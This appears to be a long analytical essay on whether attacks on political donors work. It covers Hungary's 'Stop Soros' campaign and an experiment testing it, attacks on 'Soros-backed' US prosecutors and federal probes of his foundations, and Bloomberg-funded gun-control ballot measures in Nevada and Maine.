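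In early 2024 the think tank Globsec and the polling agency Focus asked people in several countries whether Soros was trying to control their government and impose his agenda through it. Almost half of Slovaks agreed. In Hungary, nearly two-thirds of government voters agreed, but hardly any opposition voters did. Vančo and Kolozsi report that the belief was more common in Slovakia than in Hungary overall, although Orbán had attacked Soros earlier and more heavily than Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, who began in 2018.

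Dominika Hajdu, a Globsec analyst, thinks the question itself partly explains this. Orbán presented his government as a successful defence against Soros, so a loyal Fidesz voter might see Soros as a great danger and still deny that he had any hold over the government. Another polling company, Závecz Research, asked Hungarians that spring about the leaders of the European Union instead, and four in ten agreed that Soros and his family were behind them. The two polls asked about quite different claims, so they don't show that belief rose from 27 percent in 2018 to 40 percent in 2024.

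Slovaks also divided by party. Up to four in five voters of Fico's party, Smer, and of its nationalist ally SNS believed the claim, while most opposition voters rejected it. Fico managed this without anything like Orbán's spending on billboards. A trusted leader may be able to spread a story among his own voters just by repeating it, though Slovaks also heard this one from disinformation websites.

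### An experiment with Soros's name

These surveys can't show whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, because people who already supported Fidesz may have been repeating what the party told them. Hamrak and colleagues instead ran an online experiment, modelled on the national consultations, with 2,300 Hungarians recruited to match the population.

Respondents gave their views on nine policies:

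- more aid for poor people in Africa
- a boycott of Israeli companies
- freedom for civil organisations to work without government interference
- making it harder for banks to evict people who can't pay their mortgages
- subsidies for disadvantaged minorities
- bringing Hungarian troops home from abroad
- easier asylum for Syrians
- more investment in renewable energy
- legal marijuana

They answered on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a 0–100 scale. Halfway through, a message told them that Soros endorsed the policies that followed. The researchers randomized which policies each person saw before and after this message, so they could compare support for the same policies with and without his name. The main comparison excludes a random half of the sample who were shown an antisemitic statement at the start.

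The endorsement lowered average support for the policies by 2.66 points among government supporters and raised it by 1.41 points among opposition supporters. Government supporters were already 8.8 points less favourable, so the endorsement widened the gap between the two groups. The table shows the arithmetic, using an invented starting point of 50 for government supporters.

| Average support (0–100) | Government supporters | Opposition supporters | Gap |
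|---|---|---|---|
| Without Soros's endorsement | 50.0 | 58.8 | 8.8 |
| With Soros's endorsement | 47.3 | 60.2 | 12.9 |

Support falls by 2.66 points in one camp and rises by 1.41 in the other, so the gap grows by 4.07 points, almost half of 8.8. If the two camps were the same size, average support would fall by only about 0.6 points. The main result is therefore a sharper party divide rather than a general loss of support. This fits the prediction, drawn from Coppock's work, that a notorious name should move the parties in opposite directions. Both effects were larger among people who identified strongly with their side.

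The change was smaller than "almost half" makes it sound. One step on the original five-point scale equals 25 points, so the average government supporter moved by about a tenth of a step. The starting gap was also small because it averaged over policies on which the parties hardly differed, such as aid to Africa. On the freedom of civil organisations, where the parties stood 25.5 points apart, an extra four points would widen the gap by only about a sixth.

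On the other hand, Hungarians had been hearing about Soros for years, so Hamrak and colleagues find it surprising that one more mention had any effect. They take this as a sign of how strong a cue his name had become. The experiment measured only the effect of that extra mention. It doesn't show whether years of billboards had already changed people's views, or by how much.

The effect on government supporters appeared on most of the policies and held up under several statistical methods. The exception was limits on evictions, which Soros's name made government supporters view more favourably. The researchers suspect that people misread the question and thought he sided with the banks.

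The opposition's rise of 1.41 points may be a chance finding, because it was not statistically significant in two simpler analyses. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, and they originally expected Soros's name to lower support among the public as a whole. They looked at the two camps separately only after seeing the data, which gave them more chances to find a pattern by luck, although a split between government and opposition is the most obvious one to try. If the opposition did not move, the gap still grew by 2.66 points, or 30 percent, but only because government supporters moved. An identical study in the United States found no effects.

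All four researchers were affiliated with CEU at the time and the university funded the work, so they had some reason to want to show that the campaign did harm. This matters little by Bondy's test, because they published their data and anyone can rerun the analysis.

They also tested whether Soros's name worked by stirring up antisemitism. Half the sample read that "many think today" that Jews have too much influence over finance, business and the media, which raised their scores on a standard questionnaire about antisemitic beliefs by 1.5 points. If antisemitism made the name effective, Soros's endorsement should have put these people off the policies more than it did the rest of the sample, but there was no detectable difference in either camp. His name also had no larger effect on people whose answers were more antisemitic.

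This is fairly weak evidence that antisemitism played no part. The statement changed people's attitudes only slightly, and some may have been put off by such a blunt remark but still responded to a picture of a puppet master. The billboards never made the remark openly, so the experiment tested something the government had avoided doing. Hamrak and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the "Stop Soros" campaigns had nothing to do with antisemitism.

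### The 2026 election

Fidesz gradually shifted its attacks from Soros to other targets. In autumn 2023 its posters featured Soros's son Alex with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In spring 2024 the slogan "Stop Soros" became "Stop war", over the faces of George Soros and opposition politicians. By 2026 the billboards showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who is also Jewish, in the same smiling pose as Soros and with much the same caption. Fidesz told voters that Brussels, Ukraine and the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, would drag Hungary into the war with Russia.

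On April 12, 2026, Magyar's party, Tisza, won 55.8 percent of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz and its ally won 36.3 percent and 52 seats, according to Political Capital, a think tank in Budapest. In Political Capital's survey before the election, 78 percent of government supporters believed that Ukraine and Western actors were trying to draw Hungary into the war, but 62 percent of the population rejected the idea. The division resembles the one over Soros. A party that is already ahead can win with a message that only its own voters believe, but Fidesz was 20 points behind among decided voters in February and needed to win people over.

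The election result does not show that Hungarians had turned against the Soros campaign, because Fidesz ran on a different message about different people and voters had many other concerns. Magyar talked mostly about living standards, corruption and failing public services. He was also the first opponent in years whom most voters could imagine as prime minister. Leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials had damaged Orbán's claim to defend the country's independence. Fidesz had also lost its advantage in online advertising when Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025. Earlier that year, Fidesz and its allies had accounted for 87 percent of political spending on the two platforms in Hungary.

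Orbán's landslide in 2018, when Soros was on billboards across the country, is also a poor measure of the campaign's effect, though Pîrvulescu concludes from such victories that the method "worked". He won easily in 2014 too, before the main campaign began, and in 2022, when his main promise was to keep Hungary out of the war in Ukraine. In all three elections Orbán faced a weak opposition under rules his own party had written.

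## Attacks on Soros in the United States

American conservatives attacked Soros before Orbán put him on billboards. In 2010 the Fox News host Glenn Beck devoted three programmes to him under the title "The Puppet Master". Other Fox presenters took up the same charges after these programmes, according to Political Research Associates' *Enemy in the Making* (2020). In October 2018 a reporter asked President Trump whether Soros was paying for a caravan of Central American migrants. "I wouldn't be surprised," Trump replied, though he had no evidence for it.

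The phrase "Soros-backed prosecutor" is different because it usually refers to money Soros actually spent, which makes it a better test of whether attacks on him work.

### What Soros paid for

Most American counties elect their chief prosecutor, usually called the district attorney, who decides which crimes to charge and what sentences to seek. Few people follow these elections. The law professor Ronald Wright found that prosecutors seeking re-election ran unopposed about 85 percent of the time. A donor who wanted to change criminal justice could achieve far more with a million dollars in these races than in a Senate race.

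Soros began funding district attorney races in about 2015. By August 2016 he had put more than $3 million into seven races in six states, according to Politico. He seldom gave to the candidates directly. Most of the money went to committees with names such as "Justice & Public Safety", which bought advertisements independently of the campaigns. He was often their only large donor.

Soros explained his spending in the Wall Street Journal in July 2022. He wrote that Black Americans were far more likely than white Americans to go to jail, and that prosecutors who jailed fewer people for minor offences could make the system fairer without making it less safe. He said of the spending, "I have done it transparently, and I have no intention of stopping." It was transparent in that the committees' public filings named him, but a voter who saw an advertisement from "Philadelphia Justice and Public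 Safety" would have had to look up the filing to learn who had paid for it.

Critics have used the label "Soros-backed" for more than the candidates Soros funded directly. When Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, indicted Trump in 2023, Trump blamed Soros. Soros had given $1 million to the political committee of Color of Change, a racial justice group, which spent about half that amount supporting Bragg in 2021. Soros said that he had not contributed to Bragg's campaign and did not know him. The connection was real but much looser than most people would take "Soros-backed" to mean.

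### San Francisco, Los Angeles and Philadelphia

Three of the best-known prosecutors to carry the label worked in heavily Democratic places, where an attack had to persuade Democrats to succeed.

| Prosecutor | Soros money | Party labels on the ballot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesa Boudin, San Francisco | No direct gift known | No | Voters recalled him in June 2022, 55 percent to 45 |
| George Gascón, Los Angeles County | About $2.25 million in 2020 | No | Lost in November 2024, 60 percent to 40 |
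| Larry Krasner, Philadelphia | About $1.7 million in 2017 | Yes | Won again in 2021 and 2025, taking nearly two-thirds of the vote in each Democratic primary |

The election results don't correspond to how much Soros gave. Boudin lost, although Soros is not known to have given him anything directly. Soros contributed a good deal to Krasner's first victory, and Krasner won twice more. Three cases can't rule out some effect, but they make it hard to believe that the funding itself turned Democrats away.

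In San Francisco, Republicans were only about 7 percent of registered voters, so the recall needed many Democratic votes. The first petition, led by a Republican, did not get enough signatures. A former chair of the city's Democratic Party led the second, and its best-known advocate was Brooke Jenkins, a Democrat who had resigned from Boudin's office. They talked about burglaries, open drug dealing, attacks on Asian residents and cases that they said Boudin had mishandled. National conservative coverage of the recall often mentioned Soros, but his name was of little use to Democrats trying to persuade other Democrats.

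Boudin's allies made a donor attack of their own, telling voters that Republican billionaires were behind the recall. The charge was partly accurate. Supporters of the recall raised about $7 million, roughly twice as much as its opponents, and much of it came through a committee whose donors included William Oberndorf, a billionaire who also gives heavily to Republicans. The attack should have worked as a party cue in such a Democratic city, yet the recall passed by ten points. It may have kept some Democrats loyal, but voters who were angry about crime seem not to have cared much who was paying.

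Gascón's defeat was larger. He took office in December 2020 and immediately ordered his staff to stop seeking many longer sentences. Many of his own prosecutors opposed him publicly. Two attempts to recall him failed for lack of valid signatures, but by October 2024 he trailed Nathan Hochman by 30 points in a poll by the University of California, Berkeley, and the Los Angeles Times. Hochman, the Republican candidate for state attorney general in 2022, ran for district attorney as an independent. Kamala Harris won about 65 percent of the county's presidential vote in the same election, so more than a third of her voters must have chosen Hochman or skipped the district attorney contest.

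Conservatives had called Gascón Soros-backed since his first campaign, and this may have influenced some Democrats. But Californians also voted by more than two to one that day for a measure that toughened penalties for theft and drug crimes. They were turning against lenient policies generally, including in counties where Soros had never funded a prosecutor.

Crime alone doesn't explain the pattern, however. Krasner won his 2021 primary while killings in Philadelphia were rising towards a record 562 that year. The police union campaigned hard against him and parked an ice-cream truck outside his office to suggest he was soft on crime. Only registered Democrats could vote in that primary, and Krasner did well in the mostly Black neighbourhoods with the most shootings. By 2025 killings had fallen steeply, and he campaigned largely as an opponent of Trump. He beat Patrick Dugan in the Democratic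 primary, then beat him again by about three to one in November, when Dugan ran as the Republican nominee.

The ballots may explain part of the difference. Democrats in San Francisco and Los Angeles could reject a prosecutor without voting for a candidate marked as a Republican, while those in Philadelphia's general election could not. Hostility from national Republicans may even have helped Krasner, since it let him present a vote for him as a vote against Trump.

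### Whether the money is a fair target

Critics can reasonably object, without relying on conspiracy theories, that Soros's money gave one donor too much influence over local elections. In the 2017 primary Krasner received just under 60,000 votes in a city of more than 1.5 million people, so Soros's $1.7 million came to more than $28 per vote. Under the city's rules, an individual could give a candidate only about $3,000, but a committee that spent independently had no such limit. In 2015 Soros also spent more than $900,000 on one race in Caddo Parish, Louisiana, where few candidates could have raised a comparable sum.

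In such a race, one donor can decide which candidates voters hear about. Voters who later dislike the result can remove the prosecutor, but they cannot hold the donor accountable, and the donor does not live with the consequences. Critics can fairly object to this and complain that committees with bland local names concealed a national plan. The objection applies equally to a conservative billionaire who does the same.

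Soros's defenders can answer that prosecutors seldom faced competition before he got involved, and that police unions had long spent money on these races. His spending also drew attention more reliably than it won elections. In June 2018 he and allied donors supported challengers or newcomers in four California counties, and three lost. These losses weaken the claim that he buys prosecutors, but they don't make the size of his spending less of a concern.

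Neither argument settles whether the policies are good. Nick Petersen, Ojmarrh Mitchell and Shi Yan compared the 100 largest American counties in a 2024 article. They found that property crime was about 7 percent higher after progressive prosecutors took office, but found no rise in violent crime. A critic of the policies could cite the property crime finding without mentioning Soros.

The defeats have not stopped Soros from funding prosecutor campaigns. *Soros network rebuilds progressive prosecutor push after string of election losses* (Roberts and Schmad, 2026), published by Fox News, reported that Democracy PAC, the Soros family's main political committee, had given $1.7 million to the Justice & Public Safety PAC. Soros spends far more in total than he spends on prosecutors. Organisations linked to him gave Democracy PAC $102 million for the 2026 elections, according to *Billionaire George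 Soros has donated $102 million ahead of the midterms* (Osmonbekov, 2026). About half came from his private investment company and half from a nonprofit within the Open Society Foundations. Democracy PAC had raised more than $81 million for the 2020 elections and nearly $72 million for the 2024 elections.

### Soros's name and the parties

If Soros's name does so little to persuade Democrats, people probably use it because it appeals to Republicans. Those who use it most are addressing conservatives. *The Tentacles of George Soros* (Vazquez, 2026), a voters' guide published in September 2026 by the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, called him "the most notorious billionaire in politics". Tentacles, like puppet strings, are an old antisemitic image. When reports appeared in October that federal investigators had sent Krasner subpoenas, WorldNetDaily put Soros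 in its headline, *Philadelphia District Attorney and George Soros pal Larry Krasner gets hit* (2026). The reports followed a judge's request for an inquiry into how Krasner's office had handled a murder case, according to *DOJ Issues Subpoenas to Philadelphia DA Krasner* (Chastain, 2026). Soros's money has no obvious bearing on how the office handled that case.

Republicans very likely think much worse of Soros than Democrats do, but this would not show that the attacks caused the difference, because Republicans would have reason to dislike one of the Democrats' largest donors even without the attacks. The American version of the Hungarian endorsement experiment is a better test, and it found no effects.

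One explanation for the null result is that Soros means less to most Americans than to Hungarians. A Fox News presenter quoted by Political Research Associates complained that "most Americans have never even heard of George Soros". American voters also have many other party cues, such as Trump's name. The result comes from only one study, which tested endorsements of policies rather than candidates. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the label "Soros-backed" reliably sways ordinary voters, or even that it reliably deepens partisan divisions.

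### From accusation to investigation

Officials can use the "Soros-backed" label against prosecutors whether or not voters care about it. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida suspended two elected Democratic prosecutors, Andrew Warren in 2022 and Monique Worrell in 2023, after attacking prosecutors backed by Soros. In November 2024 Worrell won her office back, while Warren lost to the person DeSantis had appointed. Republicans in Pennsylvania's House of Representatives impeached Larry Krasner, Philadelphia's district attorney, in 2022, but the state Senate never tried him.

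The federal government targeted Soros himself in 2025. In August Trump accused George Soros and his son Alex, who now runs the Open Society Foundations, of supporting violent protests and called for racketeering charges. On September 10 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Five days later Vice President JD Vance, hosting Kirk's programme, promised to investigate liberal nonprofits and named the foundations (Kane 2025, *The Anti-Soros Strategy at the Heart of Trump’s War on Progressive Nonprofits*). According to Fortune (2025), the White House also pointed to the foundations without establishing any link to the killing.

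On September 22 Aakash Singh, a senior Justice Department official, told federal prosecutors to prepare investigations of the foundations. ABC News' *DOJ official directs prosecutors to prepare probes of George Soros' foundation* (2025) confirmed that the order went to offices in at least seven states. The possible charges included racketeering, arson, wire fraud and material support for terrorism, according to Axios' *Soros v. Trump* (2025). Such a broad list suggests that officials chose the target before identifying a crime. Trump had already told NBC News that Soros "should be put in jail". The foundations replied that their activities were peaceful and lawful.

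Three days after Singh's order, Trump signed a presidential memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), which does not name Soros. He directed the FBI-led terrorism task forces to investigate "institutional and individual funders" who sponsor or aid people committing political violence. He told the Treasury to trace the money and the Internal Revenue Service to make sure that no tax-exempt organisation was "directly or indirectly" financing such violence. The memorandum requires agencies to act within the law, and deliberately paying for violence is already a crime. But the memorandum also lists "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration, race, and gender" among the common threads behind the violence. Many lawful groups that Soros funds hold opinions that Trump's officials could describe in this way.

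Michigan Public (2025) reported that on the day he signed it, Trump called Soros "a likely candidate" for prosecution but did not make clear what the charge would be. FBI Director Kash Patel promised to "follow the money", according to USA Today's *Trump signs memorandum aimed at investigating liberal groups* (2025). In October the White House gave Reuters the names of nine liberal groups and donors that it said had helped to finance or plan protests where violence occurred. The foundations were on the list, but an official stressed that those named were "not necessarily potential targets", according to The Japan Times (2025).

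In December 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, issued instructions for carrying out the memorandum. She gave the FBI 30 days to report on groups whose acts might amount to domestic terrorism and on ways to disrupt them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bondi Orders FBI Extremism Intelligence Review with Antifa Focus* (2025). In *DOJ Issues Sweeping New Domestic Terrorism Directive* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter told its clients to expect investigations of funders as well as of the groups.

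As of early December 2026, no charges against Soros or the foundations were publicly known, and it was unclear how far any investigation had gone. When the Associated Press asked in May whether the Justice Department was looking into the foundations, a spokesperson declined to comment (Beaty, 2026, *‘We will not be intimidated into silence’*).

The department has gone further in two other cases, neither of which is evidence against Soros. In June 2026 a grand jury in Manhattan was investigating alleged financial crimes by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who funds American socialist groups (Nomani, 2026, *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*). Prosecutors in Alabama have charged the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that tracks extremists, with defrauding its donors through a secret programme of paid informants. That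 case was still going on in December, when Raw Story reported on a filing that it considered damaging to the government (*Todd Blanche case rocked as on-air claim undercut by own DOJ prosecutors*, 2026).

The courts could also stop prosecutors. *No Evidence* (Schulkin, Goodman and Khan, 2026) lists subpoenas, search warrants and indictments that the administration sought but judges and grand juries rejected. Some conservatives dislike the memorandum because they think a future Democratic president could use the same methods against foundations on the right, according to *Trump’s Order to Investigate Liberal Groups Is Likely to Face Legal Challenges* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025).

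### The cost to groups that take his money

An investigation can hurt an organisation long before anyone proves wrongdoing. Staff have to keep records for lawyers, and board members may worry about their own liability. Trump also told the Treasury in his memorandum to advise banks on reporting suspicious payments, which could make a cautious bank reluctant to keep a small protest group as a customer. By October 2025 the threat of investigation was already affecting advocacy groups, according to Talking Points Memo's *Stephen Miller Has ‘Central Role’ Probing Liberal Groups*. NOTUS's *‘Just the Beginning’* reported a warning that lawsuits against only a few organisations could intimidate a whole network of small ones.

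*If Federal Courts Don’t Trust This DOJ, Should Civil Rights Funders?* (Rush, Marks and Schulkin, 2026) describes how major charitable giving platforms suspended donations to the Southern Poverty Law Center after its indictment. The charges were still unproven, and the center lost a source of income without any change in what the public thought of its work. A group funded by Soros could lose donations in the same way if prosecutors charged it, or perhaps if a platform merely expected them to.

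The foundations have not retreated. In May 2026 they pledged $300 million over five years for democratic rights and economic security in the United States, including $20 million committed for that year to work such as lawsuits, tracking government corruption and defending nonprofits. They had made major layoffs in recent years, but Beaty attributes these to a long restructuring under Alex Soros, so they are poor evidence that Trump's threats worked. Other donors are adapting too. The nonprofit Democracy Fund has urged foundations to pay for protecting nonprofits and their leaders from government intimidation. Such protection may keep some grantees open, but it uses money that donors could have spent on their causes.

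## Gun control measures and the attacks on Bloomberg's money

Michael Bloomberg has paid to put gun laws before voters in several states. Ballot measures are a better test of attacks on donors than most elections, because no candidate's record or personality can explain the result. Bloomberg's name was also a weaker cue to party than Koch's or Soros's until he rejoined the Democratic Party in 2018. He had first been elected mayor of New York as a Republican and later became an independent.

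### Everytown and its main donor

Federal law requires licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to run a background check on each buyer. After a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, Congress failed to extend the checks. Gun control groups then turned to the states, as Fortune's *4 States to Weigh Tougher Gun Control in Nov. 8 Election* (2016) describes.

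The largest of these groups is Everytown for Gun Safety, which Bloomberg created in 2014 by combining a coalition of mayors with Moms Demand Action, a network of volunteers. He said he would spend $50 million on gun control that year. The gun-rights advocate John Lott wrote in *Bloomberg has little to show for millions spent on gun control* (2016) that Bloomberg gave Everytown that much every year. Everytown's political arm does not have to name its donors, so outsiders can't calculate his exact share. But in state campaigns, the committees' public filings show how much came from him and from Everytown.

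The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group, presented these campaigns as Bloomberg's. When it launched a radio advertisement in Maine in September 2016, its chief lobbyist said Mainers did not want "a New York City billionaire telling them how to live their lives", according to NRA-PVF's *NRA Launches Ad in Opposition of Question 3 in Maine* (2016). The NRA's committee in the state used the slogan "Don't NYC My Maine Gun Rights". In Nevada, *Most Nevada Sheriffs Oppose Question 1* (2016), an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, blamed "out-of-state billionaires".

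Some Democrats made the same complaint. Jeff McCabe, the Democratic majority leader in Maine's House of Representatives, accused a Bloomberg-backed group of "purchasing themselves a ballot question", according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)*. The campaign did pay a company more than $570,000 to collect the signatures it needed.

These attacks portrayed Bloomberg as an outsider whose money had bought the measures their place on the ballot. His critics could not easily accuse him of hiding the money or expecting to profit from the laws. The NRA was equally open to the charge of being an outsider, since it has its headquarters in Virginia and supplied almost all of the opposition's money in both states. Everytown attacked the NRA too, and its president said after the 2016 votes that the gun lobby might control lawmakers but "cannot bully voters", according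 to Moms Demand Action's *In Night of Electoral Surprises, Gun Safety Ballot Measures Prevail* (2016).

### The Colorado recalls

Bloomberg had already become an issue in Colorado. In March 2013 the state's Democratic legislature required background checks for private gun sales and limited magazines to 15 rounds. Gun owners collected enough signatures to force recall elections for two Democratic state senators who had supported the laws. On September 10 voters removed John Morse, the Senate president, by 51 percent to 49, and Angela Giron by 56 percent to 44.

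Bloomberg gave about $350,000 to defend the senators, and the NRA spent a similar amount against them. Overall, the senators' defenders had several times as much money as their opponents, who used Bloomberg's gift to argue that the senators answered to New York. The gift can't have caused the recall elections, because he made it after the petitions had succeeded. Morse lost by a few hundred votes, and the gift may have made the difference, but so may low turnout or the lack of mail ballots. Colorado usually mailed a ballot to every voter, but a court ruling on the deadline for candidates had prevented officials from doing so.

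The recalls frightened politicians, but the background check law survived. A third Democratic senator resigned that November rather than face a recall that could have given Republicans control of the state Senate. Democrats won back both lost seats in November 2014, on the same day that Mark Udall, a Democrat, lost his US Senate seat in Colorado.

### Nevada and Maine in 2016

On November 8, 2016, Nevada and Maine voted on nearly the same law. Each measure required private sellers to take the buyer to a licensed dealer for a background check, with exceptions for close relatives and some temporary loans. In both states a Republican governor had vetoed a background check bill in 2013.

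The votes in the table are official, and Maine's come from the Maine Secretary of State (2016). The Nevada votes, the polls and the money raised come from two Ballotpedia pages, the one on Maine and *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Question 1 (2016)*.

| | Nevada Question 1 | Maine Question 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for | 558,631 (50.4 percent) | 366,770 (48.2 percent) |
| Votes against | 548,732 (49.6 percent) | 394,157 (51.8 percent) |
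| Raised by supporters | $19.8 million | $7.3 million |
| Share from Everytown and Bloomberg | About 91 percent | About 72 percent |
| Raised by opponents | $6.7 million | $1.3 million |
| Governor | Opposed | Opposed |
| Sheriffs | All but one opposed | 12 of 16 opposed |
| Polls, for and against (percent) | July: 66–25; August: 61–26 | March: 66–26; September: 61–33; October: 52–43 |

The figure for Maine's sheriffs comes from a letter that NRA-ILA's *The Battle For Votes In Maine* (2016) publicised. Other police officers disagreed with the sheriffs. Maine's association of police chiefs endorsed Question 3, and the Las Vegas police union endorsed Question 1.

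The Bangor Daily News ran the headline *Maine rejects expanded gun background checks in rebuke to Bloomberg* (2016), while Everytown celebrated the Nevada result as a turning point. But the two measures' shares of the vote differed by little more than two percentage points. Nevada's result would have flipped if about 5,000 voters had switched sides, and Maine's if about 14,000 had.

The size of each state's cities probably explains much of that difference. Question 1 carried only Clark County, which contains Las Vegas and about two-thirds of Nevada's voters, according to the Las Vegas Sun. The county's sheriff was the one who stayed neutral. Question 3 won 64 percent in Cumberland County, which contains Portland, but carried only two of Maine's other 15 counties. Portland is too small to outvote the rest of Maine the way Las Vegas can outvote the rest of Nevada.

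The amount of Bloomberg's money does not explain why the measure won in Nevada and lost in Maine. He and Everytown paid for a larger share of the Nevada campaign, and supporters there raised about $18 for each vote cast, compared with less than $10 in Maine. If voters had punished a measure in proportion to his spending, Nevada's should have done worse. But the extra advertising may also have won votes and so hidden some of the damage.

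The attack did give opponents an appealing story about themselves. A gun instructor who had campaigned across Maine told the Portland Press Herald, "We just challenged a billionaire". David Trahan, who led the Sportsman's Alliance, a Maine hunters' group, credited "ragtag volunteers". Opponents had more than $1 million from the NRA, but they were heavily outspent and could sincerely believe the story.

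Everytown's victory in Nevada brought no immediate change. The drafters had required the FBI to run the background checks so that the state would not have to spend money on them, but the FBI refused. Adam Laxalt, the Republican attorney general, had opposed the measure and concluded that the state could not enforce it. Democrats won his office and the governorship in 2018, and in February 2019 they passed a replacement that used the state's own records. It took effect in January 2020, more than three years after the vote.

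### Why the votes fell short of the polls

National polls often find 80 to 90 percent support for background checks. Lott argued that the two votes disproved those polls, because such a popular policy would have passed in landslides. Many gun control supporters reply that the NRA's campaign misled people. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between a poll question and a law.

In 2013, 90 percent of respondents to one Maine poll favoured mandatory checks on "all potential gun buyers". The poll question did not mention loans, fees or criminal penalties, and some respondents may have thought they were approving the existing law. Yale researchers found in January 2016 that 77 percent of Americans favoured universal checks, but that 41 percent believed federal law already required them for every purchase. Only 53 percent wanted stricter gun laws. Opponents in Maine took advantage of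 this confusion with a television advertisement in which a sheriff said background checks were "already" law, which was true for dealers but not for the private sales that Question 3 covered.

A Quinnipiac University poll of Colorado voters in August 2013 found the same inconsistency. Although 82 percent supported background checks for all gun buyers, 54 percent opposed the state's new gun laws, which included those checks. A real measure would therefore probably get much less than 80 percent even without any attack on Bloomberg.

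The polls on Nevada's and Maine's own measures are a better starting point, and they put support between 60 and 70 percent. Support for ballot measures commonly falls as a vote approaches, because people hear the objections for the first time and many who are unsure vote to keep the law as it is. In two University of New Hampshire polls on Maine's measure, support fell from 61 percent in mid-September to 52 percent in late October, and opposition rose from 33 to 43 percent. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a change that large. The remaining four-point gap between the October poll and the actual result was close to that poll's margin of error.

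This usual decline can't be the whole explanation. Maine voters passed the other four citizens' initiatives on the same ballot as Question 3, including one to legalise marijuana and another to raise taxes on high incomes. They were evidently willing to vote for new laws, though two of the four passed by only about a point.

Opponents had a serious objection to Question 3, which defined a "transfer" to include lending a gun without payment. Its hunting exception covered a borrower who was out hunting legally, but Gun Owners of Maine argued that a person who lent a neighbour a rifle the night before a hunt would commit a crime. The NRA exaggerated when it said that the law would turn law-abiding citizens into criminals "overnight", but the state attorney general confirmed in an explanation for voters that the measure covered loans. Trahan said afterwards that a differently written measure might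 have had a different result. Mark Brewer, a political scientist at the University of Maine, agreed that many people would have supported a law limited to private sales. The manager of the Yes campaign thought that opponents would just have found another issue.

Washington State's experience gives this manager some support. In 2014 Washington became the first state to pass a background check law by ballot measure. Its measure was also worded broadly enough to cover loans, and its opponents made many of the same objections, but it won 59 percent of the vote. Moms Demand Action, which is part of Bloomberg's group Everytown, describes Everytown as the campaign's largest donor. But several of the other large donors, including Bill Gates and the venture capitalist Nick Hanauer, lived in the Seattle area, so it was harder to present the measure as imposed from New York.

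Brewer thought that opponents had successfully used Bloomberg's money against the measure while saying little about the NRA's. This is plausible, and the vote was so close that the attack could have decided it by changing the minds of only about 2 percent of voters. But the same advertisements warned hunters about loans and fees, so we can't tell which message worked. An earlier Maine vote suggests that Bloomberg's name was not essential. In 2014 voters there rejected limits on bear hunting by 53 percent to 47, after the Humane Society of the United States had led the campaign for the limits from outside the state. The opposition came from much the same rural areas and hunting groups as in 2016. Mainers may have distrusted outsiders in general, or just disliked restrictions on hunters.

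If the attack worked, it seems to have worked partly on Democrats. Hillary Clinton carried seven of Maine's counties in 2016, but Question 3 carried only three. In Waldo County, which she won by less than a point, only 40 percent voted for the measure, so some of her voters must have opposed it. Whether the cause was Bloomberg or the measure's details, this looks more like some Democrats breaking with their party than like voters dividing more sharply by party.

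### Maine's red flag vote in 2025

In October 2023 a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston, Maine. His family and others had warned the authorities about him, but nobody had used the state's "yellow flag" law. That law lets police ask a court to remove a dangerous person's guns after a mental health evaluation. Gun control groups proposed a "red flag" law, which would let relatives ask the court directly, with no evaluation required.

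Mainers approved the measure on November 4, 2025, by 307,911 votes to 181,601, or 63 percent to 37, according to the Maine Secretary of State's *Official Results of November 2025 Referendum Election* (2025). The governor again opposed it, but this time the governor was a Democrat, Janet Mills, who had helped write the yellow flag law. The state's largest police union and the Sportsman's Alliance also opposed the measure.

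The Yes campaign had raised about $860,000 by late October, less than an eighth of what supporters of Question 3 had raised in 2016, according to the Sun Journal, a Lewiston newspaper. This included a $190,000 loan from the Maine Gun Safety Coalition and $100,000 from Giffords, a national group that former congresswoman Gabby Giffords founded after a gunman shot her in 2011. Everytown was not among the major donors that newspapers and Ballotpedia named. The NRA gave nothing to the opposition, which spent only $108,000, according to WBUR's *Mainers pass ballot question enacting red-flag gun law* (2025).

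Opponents used a milder version of the old attack. The president of Gun Owners of Maine said that her side had none of "those $100,000 Giffords donations", and after losing, the opposition complained that out-of-state groups had outspent it. The Yes campaign answered that the "vast majority" of its money came from within Maine, but by its own figures the share was about 58 percent. Supporters also attacked their opponents' money, with less justification. Othot (2025), in *Former Arizona Congresswoman Raising Money to Push Red Flag Laws Ballot Referendum*, quoted an October fundraising email in which Giffords warned that "the gun lobby is spending big". At the end of September the opposition had raised less than $65,000, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine ballot initiative campaigns raise $3.3 million ahead of Nov. 2025 election* (2025).

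Too much else had changed in Maine to credit gun control's win there to Bloomberg staying in the background. The Lewiston shooting had given voters a local reason to act, and Lewiston approved the measure by 36 points. Red flag laws may also be easier to pass than background checks, because they affect only people whom a judge considers dangerous. Washington State approved one with about 70 percent of the vote on the day Question 3 failed in Maine, and Everytown was the second-largest donor to the Washington campaign.

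Turnout also mattered. The red flag law won with about 59,000 fewer votes than Question 3 received when it lost, because the opposing vote fell by more than half. Many Democrats also had a reason to vote that day, since the ballot included a conservative proposal to require photo identification and restrict absentee voting. That proposal lost by 64 percent to 36, nearly the reverse of the red flag result. But the red flag law also had support outside Democratic areas. The Maine Gun Safety Coalition's *ERPO Ballot Result Highlights* reports that the law won 12 of the state's 16 counties and 53 percent of the vote in the more conservative of its two congressional districts.

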